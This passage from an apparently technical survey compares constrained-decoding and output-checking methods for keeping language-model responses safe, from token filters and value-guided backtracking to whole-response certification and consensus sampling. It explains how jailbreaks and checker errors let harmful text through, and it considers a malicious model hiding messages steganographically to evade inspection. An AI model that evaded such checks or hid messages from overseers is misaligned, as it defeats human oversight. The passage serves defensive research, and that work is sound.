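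The filtered output was sometimes far from the conditioned distribution. For strings of balanced brackets up to 16 characters long, the total variation distance was 0.996 with Qwen3-8B. This is an extreme case, since the model would write a balanced string only about once in ten million attempts without the filter. With a toy model, the distance was 0.418, and the filtered strings averaged 5.9 characters, compared with 2.8 under the conditioned distribution. A filter allows another opening bracket whenever the string can still be closed, even if the model is unlikely to close it.

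### Weighting tokens by the value function

The correction is to weight each token by how likely the model is to reach a permitted ending after it. Let V(y) be the probability that a text beginning with y ends up permitted if the model continues without a filter. This is the value function for a yes-or-no score. The system then samples the next token x with probability

p(x | y) · V(yx) / V(y).

These probabilities sum to 1 because V(y) is the average of V(yx) over the model's next tokens. When we multiply them over a whole response, each V in a numerator cancels the same V in the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator, which is 1 for a permitted text, and the first denominator, which is P. The result is p(x₁…x_T)/P, exactly the conditioned distribution. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the formula and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition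 a random process on how it ends.

In the three-bit example, V is 3/8 at the start, 1/4 after a 1 and 1/2 after a 0. The corrected probability of starting with 1 is therefore 1/2 × (1/4)/(3/8) = 1/3. A filter checks only whether each value is above zero, so it leaves this probability at 1/2. Nie and colleagues prove that filtering gives the right next-token probabilities only when V is the same for every allowed token.

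Speculative sampling can also use the corrected probabilities as its target. When Nie and colleagues did this for four small sets of permitted JSON texts (JSON is a common data format), the output was within 0.0052 of the conditioned distribution and the system accepted 94.7% of drafted tokens.

For most constraints, however, nobody can compute V exactly. Nie and colleagues prove that for general grammars the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They also bound the effect of using an estimate. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, and the allowed tokens' average value is V̄, the total variation error at that step is at most

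δ / (V̄ − δ).

An estimate accurate to 0.05 keeps the error below 0.12 when V̄ = 0.5, but the same bound requires an accuracy of about 0.001 when V̄ = 0.01. Estimates therefore need to be most accurate when the model is least likely to produce permitted text, and an attack can create this situation.

Estimates that take little compute gave mixed results. One adds up the probabilities of the tokens that the checker would allow one step ahead. It reduced the toy model's distance from 0.418 to 0.359, but on one set of JSON texts it increased the distance from 0.575 to 0.622. Letting the model finish each candidate eight times reduced the toy model's distance to 0.018, but required 86 model passes per position.

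In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small predictor instead. They let the language model write 1,000 texts without a filter, record which ones satisfy the grammar, and train the predictor to estimate this from the checker's internal state and the next token. On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the corrected output's KL divergence from the target was on average four to five times lower than with filtering. The simpler of two predictors was also slightly faster than filtering, at 2.5 seconds per text instead of 3.0, probably because there were fewer long, forced completions. On one of four database queries, however, filtering alone was closer to the target than any version of the predictor. The method still produces only permitted texts, but it doesn't guarantee that they appear in the right proportions.

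### Reweighting filtered drafts

Another approach is to filter as usual and correct the result afterwards. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from the importance weight of a filtered text, which is the product m₁ · m₂ · m₃ · … that the filter divided by. The method generates N filtered texts and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. In the three-bit example, 100 has weight 1/4 and the others 1/2. The probability of getting 100 falls from 50% with one text to 42% with two and 35% with ten, approaching the correct 33%.

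This wastes effort on drafts that have gone wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the correction while the texts are still being written:

1. Extend each of the N unfinished texts by one filtered token.
2. Multiply each text's weight by the mass the filter kept at that step.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw N texts from the current set in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and make the weights equal again.

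In the PyTorch example, a draft that has reached "matrix_" keeps only 0.4% of the probability mass at the next step, so its weight falls by a factor of about 240. Copies of drafts that began differently are likely to replace it. The mix approaches the conditioned distribution as N grows, but some of the distortion remains at any fixed N.

Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten drafts on four tasks. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote database queries, filtering raised its accuracy from 53% to 56%, and reweighting whole texts raised it to 60%. When the task was to infer an agent's goal from its plan, reweighting made no significant difference (9% accuracy before, 8% after). The full system reached 42% on that task, but it also ran simulations to check the goals. Loula and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be less severe in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

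Both methods need the value of mₜ, and computing it exactly means checking every token in the vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with adaptive weighted rejection sampling, an extension of their sampler that never draws a refused token twice. To estimate mₜ, it keeps drawing after the first success until a token passes again (possibly the same one). If the tokens refused before the first success had total probability ψ, and there were n refusals in all, the estimate is

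(1 − ψ) / (n + 1).

The estimate is correct on average. Suppose A, B and C have draft probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A is banned. The true mass is then 0.4. If the sampler draws A first, which happens 60% of the time, the estimate is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Otherwise, the estimate is 1/2 if the sampler draws A in the second round and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4. Sequential Monte Carlo can use these estimates in place of the true masses and still approach the conditioned distribution.

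On a pattern-matching task, the adaptive sampler without reweighting took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.9 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary. Adding sequential Monte Carlo with five drafts raised accuracy from 78% to 90% on JSON and from 18% to 53% on goal inference, though the JSON task took almost three times as long. It brought no gain on pattern matching or molecule design, the two tasks where the checker allowed a token only if a permitted ending existed. Some of the improvement on the other tasks may therefore come from escaping dead ends that a perfect checker would have prevented, rather than from better proportions among the permitted texts.

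### Markov chains and tractable proposals

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly revises one text instead of keeping many. The system starts with a filtered text, cuts it at a random point, and writes a new ending through the filter. It then keeps either the old text or the new one, using an acceptance rule that compares their probabilities under the model and corrects for how likely the system was to propose each. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a common Markov chain method.

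The simplest version always rewrites the whole text. It accepts the new text with probability equal to that text's importance weight divided by the old one's, capped at 1. In the three-bit example, the system always accepts a move away from 100 but accepts a move to it only half the time. The probability of 100 falls from 50% to 37.5% after one step and 34.4% after two. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that every text along the way is permitted, that the distribution converges to the conditioned one, and that the total variation distance between the two never increases.

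After ten steps, the three versions of the method had reduced the estimated KL divergence by factors of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with filtering. The method also generated test files for SQLite, a database program. Only 2 of 500 unfiltered files from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model satisfied the grammar, so generating files without a filter and discarding the failures would have been slow. A testing tool reached 28.3% of SQLite's branches when it started from 100 filtered files, and 33.7% when it started from files made by the best Markov chain version. However, among the three versions, those closer to the conditioned distribution reached slightly fewer branches, so better proportions don't fully explain the gain.

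Dang and colleagues keep sequential Monte Carlo but improve the drafts. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model, to imitate the language model. When the constraint is a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, it is easy to compute the simpler model's exact chance of reaching a permitted ending. The system uses this chance as an approximate value function when it proposes tokens. It also removes any token that cannot lead to a permitted ending within the length limit. Ordinary filters often don't check this, so they can reach the limit before the text is finished.

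On a task where the model has to call software functions in JSON, ordinary filtering with four drafts satisfied the constraint 95.3% of the time, and the new method always satisfied it. The new method's accuracy with four drafts was 70.5%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary filtering with 16. But it took 3 to 10 times as long per token as unfiltered generation, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, whereas ordinary filtering took only 8% longer. With a single draft, where no reweighting is possible, the new method was 56% accurate on database queries, compared with 60% for ordinary filtering.

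### When the proportions matter for safety

Sometimes any permitted text will do. Botta and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where one correct answer is enough. If the checker's definition covers every harm that matters, the mix of permitted texts affects only how useful the answers are, not how safe they are. For example, a system that must never reveal a certain password is equally safe with filtering and conditioning, because both give every text containing the password a probability of zero.

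The wrong mix matters for safety when some permitted texts are worse than others. Take the earlier jailbreak example, in which the model opens with "Sure" 65% of the time and "Sorry" 35% of the time. Suppose all of the "Sorry" responses are permitted, but after "Sure" the model next writes a forbidden token 99% of the time. Filtering blocks that token but leaves the opening unchanged, so 65% of responses still start to comply and then continue in a way the checker failed to forbid. Conditioning on the whole response being permitted lowers the share of "Sure" openings to 1.8%, because so few of those responses are permitted. Importance weighting with ten filtered drafts lowers it to 3.8%.

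On ordinary prompts P is usually close to 1, so filtering and conditioning give similar distributions overall. But a developer who has found that a harm is rare in the unfiltered model can't assume it stays rare after filtering, as in the example of the unlisted chemical. Conditioning can raise the harm's probability by a factor of at most 1/P.

That factor can become dangerous under attack. Suppose that under an attack only 0.1% of the model's responses are permitted, and half of those contain a harm that the checker's definition omits. The unfiltered model produces that harm once in 2,000 responses, while a perfectly conditioned system produces it in half of its responses.

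## Harms spread over many tokens and checkers that misjudge unfinished text

A perfect checker blocks every forbidden response, though it may change how often each permitted response appears. Real checkers have to judge a text before it is finished, and they sometimes get it wrong. The problem is worst for sequence-level harms, which can't be identified from any single token.

### A harm in two pieces

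Suppose a response has two places where the model can include a piece of information. The model includes each piece with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Each piece is harmless alone, but together they are dangerous. A response is equally likely to contain neither piece, only the first, only the second, or both, so a quarter of the model's responses are harmful.

The table compares several checkers. The last column gives the share of the model's safe responses that the system can no longer produce.

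| Checker | Harmful responses | Safe responses lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sees one token alone, allows both pieces | 25% | 0 |
| Sees one token alone, blocks the second piece | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sees one token alone, blocks both pieces | 0 | 2/3 |
| Sees the text so far | 0 | 0 |
| Value threshold of 1/2 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Value threshold above 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |

When text is harmful only if it contains both of two pieces, a checker with access to only the current token can't determine whether the other piece is already present, so it must either allow the harm or block some safe responses. With access to the text so far, it can allow the first piece and block the second only when it would complete the pair.

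A value threshold uses the value function, which is the chance that an unfinished text ends safe. In this example, this chance is 1/2 after the first piece, 1 if the model leaves that piece out, and 0 once both pieces are present. A threshold above 1/2 blocks the first piece, although half of the responses that contain it would have been safe.

The warning comes later when a harm needs more pieces. If it needs ten such pieces, the value is still 97% after five and 50% after nine, so a 20% threshold does nothing until the tenth. If the system streams its text, the user already has nine pieces by then and may find the tenth elsewhere.

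### Why unfinished text is hard to judge

It can be very hard to tell whether an unfinished text can still become a permitted one, even when finished texts are easy to check. Botta and colleagues prove this with the knapsack problem. The input is a list of D whole numbers and a target sum. A text is a string of D bits that selects numbers from the list, and it is permitted if the selected numbers add up to the target. Checking a finished text requires only addition. But writing even one permitted text is NP-hard, so no known method does it for every list in time polynomial in the length of the input.

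Suppose a text uses one bit per number to select from 11, 7, 5 and 3, and is permitted only if the selected numbers add up to 15. A text that selects 11 has already failed, because no selection from 7, 5 and 3 adds up to 4. A prefix checker has to recognise this at the first bit. If it could always do this, the system could easily write a permitted text by trying both bits at each position and keeping one that could still succeed. The checker therefore has to do the hard part, which is working out whether the remaining numbers can still reach the target.

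In Botta and colleagues' comparison, filtering bit by bit instead of discarding whole strings reduces calls to the language model from 2^D · D to 2D. The comparison leaves out the checker's work and assumes the checker is perfect.

Their other hard example shows that knowing the rule may not be enough. The model writes D − 1 random bits, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match a secret string, in which case it makes the number even. Only texts with an even number of ones are permitted, so the model can write exactly one permitted text. Without the secret, the number of model calls needed to find that text grows exponentially with D.

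A checker that used only the rule would not help here. It would pass every unfinished text, because some last bit would always make the number of ones even, and then it would usually block the only last bit the model would write. The value function depends on the model as well as the rule, so it is zero for any beginning that doesn't match the secret, but computing it would require finding the secret.

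In practice, developers estimate values by training a network on responses labelled safe or unsafe, much as Özgü and colleagues did for grammars.

### Value-filtered decoding

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses such estimates as a filter. The system draws the next token x from the language model p and keeps it if V(yx) is at least a threshold c, where y is the text so far and V is the value function. Otherwise, it draws again, so the tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities, as with any yes-or-no veto.

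With exact values, the filtered system is provably at least as likely as the model to finish safely from any point it can reach. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. V(y) is the average value over the model's next tokens, and removing the tokens with the lowest values can't reduce that average.

If the values are exact, any threshold above zero removes every unsafe response, because a finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. The filter also cannot run out of permitted tokens after the first one, because V(y) is an average over the possible next tokens, so at least one of them must have a value of V(y) or more. Any harm that remains in a real system therefore comes from errors in the estimates or shortcuts in the sampling.

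The filter can also interfere with responses that would have been safe anyway. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability P, the share of those safe responses whose value ever drops below c is at most

(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − P)/P).

With a threshold of 0.2 and a prompt that the model answers safely 95% of the time, this bound is about 1.3%. Einbinder and colleagues derive it from Ville's inequality, a result about fair games, but simple counting gives the same figure. Of the unfiltered responses whose value drops below 0.2 at some point, fewer than one in five end safely, so there are at least four unsafe ones for every safe one. Since 5% of all responses are unsafe, at most 1.25% of all responses are safe ones whose value dropped below 0.2, which is about 1.3% of the safe responses.

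The bound doesn't grow with the length of the response, unlike most limits on token-level methods. It is also tight in the two-piece example, where P is 3/4 and a threshold just above 1/2 loses a third of the safe responses. It is much weaker under attack. If a jailbreak reduces P to 0.2, the bound at the same threshold rises to 100%.

### Setting the threshold with estimated values

Einbinder and colleagues estimate values with a small network that takes the language model's internal state as input after each token. The network ranked responses well, but its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The formula for needless interventions may not hold when estimates are this inaccurate, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration.

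They collect responses that the model wrote without a filter and that a judge labelled safe, and record the lowest value estimated at any point in each one. They then choose the highest threshold at which only a small share of these responses would have triggered the filter. For a target rate α of 5% and 860 safe responses, roughly the number they had for one dataset, at most 42 may fall below the threshold. The chance of a needless intervention on a new safe response is then at most 5% on average, provided it comes from the same mix of prompts.

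This guarantee concerns only safe responses, so it holds for any estimator, even a useless one, and does not limit how many unsafe responses get through.

The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that includes many harmful requests. Without the filter, 84% of responses were safe.

| Target rate α | Responses unchanged | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
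| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At α = 5%, the filter did not measurably improve safety. At α = 45%, it reduced unsafe responses from 16% to 6.5% but changed more than half of all responses. The safety figures have standard errors of one to three points. A developer would want some of the decline in helpfulness, since the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful. On another dataset, BeaverTails, safety rose from 86% without the filter to 90% at α = 45% and 95% at α = 85%.

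Value-filtered decoding left many responses unchanged, which was its main advantage over the other methods. Those methods adjust token probabilities or acceptance rates according to the estimated value, and they changed every response. Value-filtered decoding balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did, and sometimes better.

A threshold can also be less sensitive to errors than exponential weighting, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. Suppose every estimate may be off by up to 0.1, the tokens that should pass hold 90% of the probability, and the tokens within 0.1 of the threshold hold 5% on each side. The errors can then shift the next-token distribution by at most about 6% in total variation, compared with 46% for weights of e^(10V). When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation twice that of the estimates within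 a response, the share of safe responses on BeaverTails fell only from 92.5% to 89.5%. The drop may have been small because the noise was still small compared with the difference in value between safe and unsafe responses.

The filter sometimes turned a safe response into a harmful one, which couldn't happen with exact values. In one example, a user asked how to make a crack pipe, and the unfiltered model wrote a warning that the judge labelled safe. The filter changed a token in the first sentence, and the new response went on to describe how people make crack pipes.

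The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 responses. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the network learns to miss it too, and the test counts the resulting responses as safe.

### Errors that grow with length

The correction for filtering described earlier samples each token in proportion to p(x | y) · V(yx), so it also relies on exact values of V. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in these values can ruin the method over a long text.

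In their first example, the model writes T letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a text is permitted if it contains no c, so each letter of the correct output is equally likely to be a or b. Suppose the estimator is exact except that it overrates every unfinished text ending in a by 10%. The sampler then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

The difference is barely noticeable for one letter but accumulates over many. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. It grows roughly as the error times the square root of the number of letters until it approaches 1.

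This matters for harms that depend on the whole text. Suppose a 1,000-letter text counts as harmful if it contains more than 550 a's. The correct distribution produces such a text about 0.07% of the time, while the sampler produces one about 4.5% of the time. No single choice of letter looks wrong. (A filter that checked only whether each value was above zero would get the right answer here, because the true value is the same after a as after b.)

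In the second example, the model writes random bits and the reward favours ones, so under the target distribution each bit is a 1 about 73% of the time. The estimator lags by one token, giving each text the true value it had before its last bit. At each step, both possible next bits get the same estimate, so the reward has no effect on the sampler, which writes ones only half the time. Every estimate is still within a factor of two of the true value.

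The delayed estimates show whether a bit was a good choice, but only after the system has written the next bit, so a sampler that never goes back can't use them.

### When errors do not grow

Rohatgi and colleagues also find that the errors don't accumulate when each estimate equals the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. Exact values always have this property. Estimates that have it too are the exact values for some slightly different final score, so the sampler reproduces the distribution for that score.

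Write V̂ for the estimates and p* for the correct distribution. As with exact values, the estimates at intermediate steps cancel over a whole response, leaving

s(x)/p*(x) = ( V̂(x)/V(x) ) · ( V(start)/V̂(start) ).

If every estimate is within a factor of 1.1 of the truth, no response is more than 1.1² = 1.21 times as likely as it should be, whatever its length. This is a max-divergence of 0.28 bits for the whole response. Without the averaging property, the factor of 1.21 could apply at every token, and the limit for 100 tokens would be about 190 million times. In the example with a's and b's, a text of 100 a's is about 105 times as likely as it should be.

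A network that predicts values directly won't necessarily satisfy the averaging property. One way to guarantee it is to train a second language model and define the values using the ratio of its probabilities to the original model's. Sampling with these values is the same as sampling from the second model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers found such implicit values more effective for guiding individual tokens, though they may be harder to learn. The limit of 1.21 also assumes that the second model's probabilities for whole responses are nearly right, which is a strong assumption for a long text.

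### Backtracking

If a checker detects mistakes late, the system can go back and correct them. Botta and colleagues used a simple version in which, when the checker rejects the text, the system erases a fixed number of tokens, rewrites them by always taking the model's most likely token, and continues. The developer has to choose how many tokens to erase and how often the system may erase them.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which decides at random whether to go back, with probabilities that come from the values. It treats all unfinished texts as a tree in which each text branches into its possible next tokens. From a text y, the system chooses among these moves:

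- Add a token x, with weight p(x | y) · V̂(yx).
- Delete the last token of y, with weight V̂(y).

It picks a move with probability proportional to these weights. The analysed version also stays where it is half the time, which helps the proof. The only real change from ordinary value-weighted sampling is the option to delete.

To see why this corrects the errors, let p(y) be the probability that the model's text begins with y. Multiply the weights for moving away from any text by that text's probability. The move from y to yx then has weight

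p(y) · p(x | y) · V̂(yx) = p(yx) · V̂(yx),

and so does the move back from yx to y. In the long run, the system therefore makes each move as often as its reverse, and the time it spends at each text is proportional to the total weight of that text's connections. A finished text has only one connection, to the text without its last token. Its weight is p(x) · V̂(x). If the checker scores finished texts correctly, the finished texts appear in exactly the right proportions, even if the values of unfinished texts are wrong.

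In the two-piece example, suppose the estimator gives a value of 1 whether or not the first piece is present, but scores finished responses correctly. Under ordinary value-weighted sampling, 50% of responses would contain only the first piece, when the correct share is 1/3. Under VGB, when the first piece is present, finishing safely has weight 1/2, adding the second piece has weight 0, and going back has weight 1, so VGB goes back two times out of three. When the first piece is absent, it goes back only half the time. Over a long run, each of the three safe responses appears equally often.

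### What VGB guarantees and what it costs

The main theorem assumes that the final scores are exact and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. After a number of steps that grows roughly as T² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ), the system has reached a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T). When the text is finished, the output's distribution is within total variation distance δ of the correct one. If the text is unfinished, the system starts again.

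Both of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples satisfy the requirement on unfinished texts, so VGB corrects them when the final scores are exact. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about T³ steps in total for a T-token response, compared with T for ordinary sampling. A 100-token response therefore takes about a million steps instead of a hundred. A known modification makes the system more likely to stay at finished texts, which reduces the total to about T², or ten thousand steps.

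The error δ appears only inside a logarithm, so reducing it from 1% to one in a million triples the number of steps. This is useful for rare harms, where an additive error of 1% would be far too large.

But these assumptions are hard to meet. If an unfinished text has a one-in-a-million chance of ending safe, the estimate must also be close to one in a million, so an estimate of 1% would be too high by a factor of 10,000. Final scores must also be exact, which is even harder to achieve for safety because a judge may misread a finished response and some harms may be impossible to detect by inspection.

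Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result that allows larger errors on some texts, as long as the ratio of estimated to true values and its inverse each average at most 1 + ε over texts from the correct distribution. The final scores may contain errors too. This result guarantees only that the system seldom makes a good response extremely rare. With 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, responses that make up at least 90% of the correct distribution are at most about 58,000 times rarer than they should be. The proof requires on the order of T⁵/δ⁴ steps, which is 10¹⁴ here, though the researchers did not try to optimise this figure. The bound also doesn't limit how often harmful responses appear, which is what matters for safety.

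Standard training may not satisfy even this weaker condition, because it usually controls the average difference between estimates and outcomes, not their ratio. Suppose only one 40-bit text is permitted, and the estimator returns zero for the first 20 bits and exact values afterwards. Its estimates are never off by more than one in a million, but the system gets no guidance until it has guessed the first 21 bits, which takes about a million attempts on average.

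A small average ratio error over the *model's own* responses isn't enough either. An estimator can be accurate on almost everything the model writes but useless on texts the model rarely writes, even when those texts make up most of the correct distribution. This problem is serious under attack, when the model may rarely write anything safe.

### Experiments with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained value networks for the example with a, b and c. For texts of 5 to 10 letters, VGB matched the correct distribution more closely than ordinary value-weighted sampling did, and its advantage grew with length.

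A second experiment tested delayed feedback. The model wrote bits in blocks of four or five, and the last bit of each block depended on whether the earlier bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A text was permitted if all of these last bits were zero. The networks quickly learned to recognise a completed bad block, but took much longer to recognise one that was about to go wrong. Until then, a sampler without backtracking had to guess correctly in every block, which has a 1 in 256 chance of success with eight blocks. VGB could delete the bad bits and try again, and it found permitted texts in less wall-clock time.

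The tests with language models were small. On strings of balanced brackets, VGB achieved combinations of accuracy and variety that methods choosing among several short continuations didn't reach with a similar number of model calls. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92 to 70 (standard errors 7 and 8). It didn't clearly change the types of object in the test cases or how many of the test cases were distinct.

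In the last experiment, which used no trained values, the same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". Filtering token by token can leave the model halfway through a phrase that it can't finish naturally. VGB could back out of such phrases, and another language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings.

In all of these experiments, VGB stopped at the first finished text to save time. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut reintroduces some bias. In the two-piece example, VGB with this shortcut would produce the response with only the first piece 40% of the time, compared with 50% without backtracking and the correct 33%.

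## Accepting or refusing whole responses

Backtracking still depends on estimates for unfinished text. A system can avoid them by waiting until a response is complete and then accepting or refusing all of it. In the earlier two-piece example, a judge of finished responses rejects a quarter of them, and the three safe kinds each make up a third of the rest, which is the correct mix. If the harm needs ten such pieces, the judge rejects one response in 1,024. However, the system can't stream its text, and it has to discard the whole draft if one passage is bad.

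### Coverage over whole responses

A system that redrafts until a response passes performs classical rejection sampling with complete texts as the candidates. The expected number of drafts is again the largest ratio of target probability to draft probability, now taken over complete responses. Rohatgi and colleagues call this ratio the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

If a yes-or-no judge accepts 99% of drafts, the system needs 1.01 drafts on average, however long they are. If an attack lowers the acceptance rate to 0.1%, the system needs 1,000 drafts on average.

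The ratio grows much faster when the target differs from the draft model at every token. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a ratio of 2 at each token can become 2^T over a response of T tokens. Suppose the draft model writes random bits and the target always writes ones. Each 1 is twice as likely under the target, but a text of 100 ones is 2^100 times as likely, so the system needs about 10^30 drafts. A token-level sampler would need about 200 single-token drafts if its values for unfinished text were exact.

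### VALID

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a whole-response check to keep a chatbot on its subject. A medical chatbot, for example, shouldn't help with tax fraud, even if a user finds a jailbreak. The verifier is usually the larger model, but in the paper's method, VALID, a large general model q writes the response and the verifier p is a small "guide" model trained only on text from the permitted domain.

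The system drafts a response x of T tokens and accepts it if

log( q(x | prompt) / p(x) ) ≤ k · T.

After a rejection it drafts again, and after R rejections it returns nothing. For every prompt and every response,

s(x | prompt) ≤ R · 2^(kT) · p(x).

The system never emits a response x that fails the test. If x passes, then q(x | prompt) is at most 2^(kT) · p(x), so each attempt returns x with at most that probability. Adding this up over R attempts proves the bound.

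The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, because the system computes the guide's probability for the response alone. No prompt an attacker chooses can therefore raise the limit. Emde and colleagues give the example of a prompt that orders the model to repeat the sentence "The cow drinks milk". The prompt makes this sentence very likely under q, and so more likely to fail the test. To get a given text past the test, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the general model unlikely to write it.

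### How the VALID bound changes with length

The threshold grows with T because the log ratio does. Suppose the general model gives every token of a response a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to tokens of an in-domain response and 0.01 to tokens of an out-of-domain one. The log ratio is then 1 bit per token for the in-domain response and 3.3 bits per token for the out-of-domain one. A fixed threshold of 10 bits would reject in-domain responses longer than 10 tokens and accept out-of-domain ones of up to 3 tokens. A threshold of 2 bits per token would accept the in-domain responses and reject the out-of-domain ones at every length.

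With that threshold and one attempt, the bound for the out-of-domain response is (4 × 0.01)^T, or about 10^−14 at 10 tokens. In general, the bound shrinks with length only if the geometric mean of the guide's per-token probabilities is below 2^(−k). Above that value, the bound grows with length and soon rules nothing out.

Each of these bounds applies to a single text. Bounding the chance of *any* forbidden response would require adding up the bounds for all of them, which Emde and colleagues consider intractable. The sum can also easily exceed 1, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability. For example, if a forbidden answer has 40 places where either of two synonyms would do, it has about 10^12 wordings, and a bound of 10^−10 on each adds up to more than 100.

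Adding up the guide's probabilities instead gives s(H) ≤ R · 2^(kT) · p(H) for any set H of T-token responses. This bound grows with T just as it would under a max-divergence budget of k bits per token. In the medical tests, the threshold that best separated the two kinds of response was k = 5.35. At 20 tokens, 2^(kT) is then 2^107, so the bound limits s(H) only if the guide's probability of producing a response in H is below about 10^−32. Length normalisation makes the check practical, but it gives up most of the advantage of judging the response as a whole.

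### Experiments with VALID

Emde and colleagues tested three domains: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, Llama-3-8B wrote the answers and a guide with 184 million parameters checked them. The out-of-domain texts were answers to questions on subjects like geography.

With thresholds that rejected 10% of in-domain texts, 95% of out-of-domain texts had a bound below 10^−10 in all three domains. At k = 5.35, the medical system rejected 99% of out-of-domain texts and 1% of in-domain ones.

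The check's effect on performance was measured on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. A question counted toward the score only if the general model chose the right answer and the reference long answer passed the check. Without a check, the score was 73.4%. It fell to 66.7% when the bound on every out-of-domain test text had to be at most 10^−5, and to 47.7% when it had to be at most 10^−10. The check was applied to reference answers, so these scores don't directly measure how often the system would refuse its own answers.

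Retrying is worthwhile here because allowing five attempts instead of one cut false rejections by about half at most thresholds, while raising the bound only by a factor of five. Deploying the guide, a small domain-only model, on its own would sacrifice accuracy. On a toy task, it completed 60% to 67% of sequences correctly, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

However, the guide doesn't see the prompt, so it can't check whether a response suits the question. "Once a year" is a fine answer to how often to file a tax report but a terrible answer to how often to shower, and a tax chatbot's guide can't distinguish the two cases. Emde and colleagues also warn that a small guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID could therefore stop a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but I would not expect it to catch a dangerous dose, since such a model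 has trouble distinguishing wrong medical advice from correct advice.

### Harms that inspection cannot find

A judge of whole responses can still catch only what it can recognise. Kalai and colleagues consider harms that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as steganography, the hiding of a message in an innocent-looking text or image. They show three generated pictures of a horse in a meadow, one of which encodes a made-up credit card number. Some steganographic schemes are provably intractable to detect, however capable the inspector. A security hole planted in a long program may also be impossible to find by reading the code.

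A model's probabilities can reveal a hidden number that inspecting the picture doesn't. To hide the number, the model has to favour pictures that encode it, so it gives the picture it produces a much higher probability than ordinary models would. Consensus sampling compares the probabilities that several models give a response, and is less likely to accept the response when one model's probability is much higher than the others'.

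Refusing whole responses sometimes means discarding the best answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this loss is unavoidable, because a model that alone produces the best answer could also be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that was adopted by the US standards agency NIST and later turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

### Consensus sampling

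Suppose there are m models with distributions p₁, …, p_m, and at least g of them are safe, though nobody knows which. (Kalai and colleagues write k and s for these numbers.) The algorithm makes up to R attempts:

1. Pick one of the m models at random and let it write a complete response x.
2. Compute the probability of x under all m models.
3. Accept x with probability equal to the average of the g *lowest* of these probabilities, divided by the average of all m.

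If every attempt fails, the system returns nothing.

Write c(x) for the average of the g lowest probabilities. The chance of drafting x in one attempt is the average of all m, which cancels the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so one attempt emits x with probability c(x). Let Z be the sum of c(x) over all responses. An attempt then succeeds with probability Z, and the chance of returning nothing is exactly

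(1 − Z)^R.

For the safety bound, take any harmful set H and the g models that are least likely to produce it. For each response x, c(x) is at most the average of those g models' probabilities, because c(x) averages the g lowest. Adding up over H and over at most R attempts gives

s(H) ≤ R · (average probability of H under the g safest models).

The bound holds for every prompt and every H at once, so nobody has to define or detect the harm.

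In another example, Models 1 and 2 are safe and Model 3 is malicious. Models 1 and 2 have the probabilities from the A, B, C example, except that each also writes a harmful response D one time in a million. Model 3 always writes D.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Chance of passing | Output, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
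| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0000028 |
| Nothing | | | | | | 0.013 |

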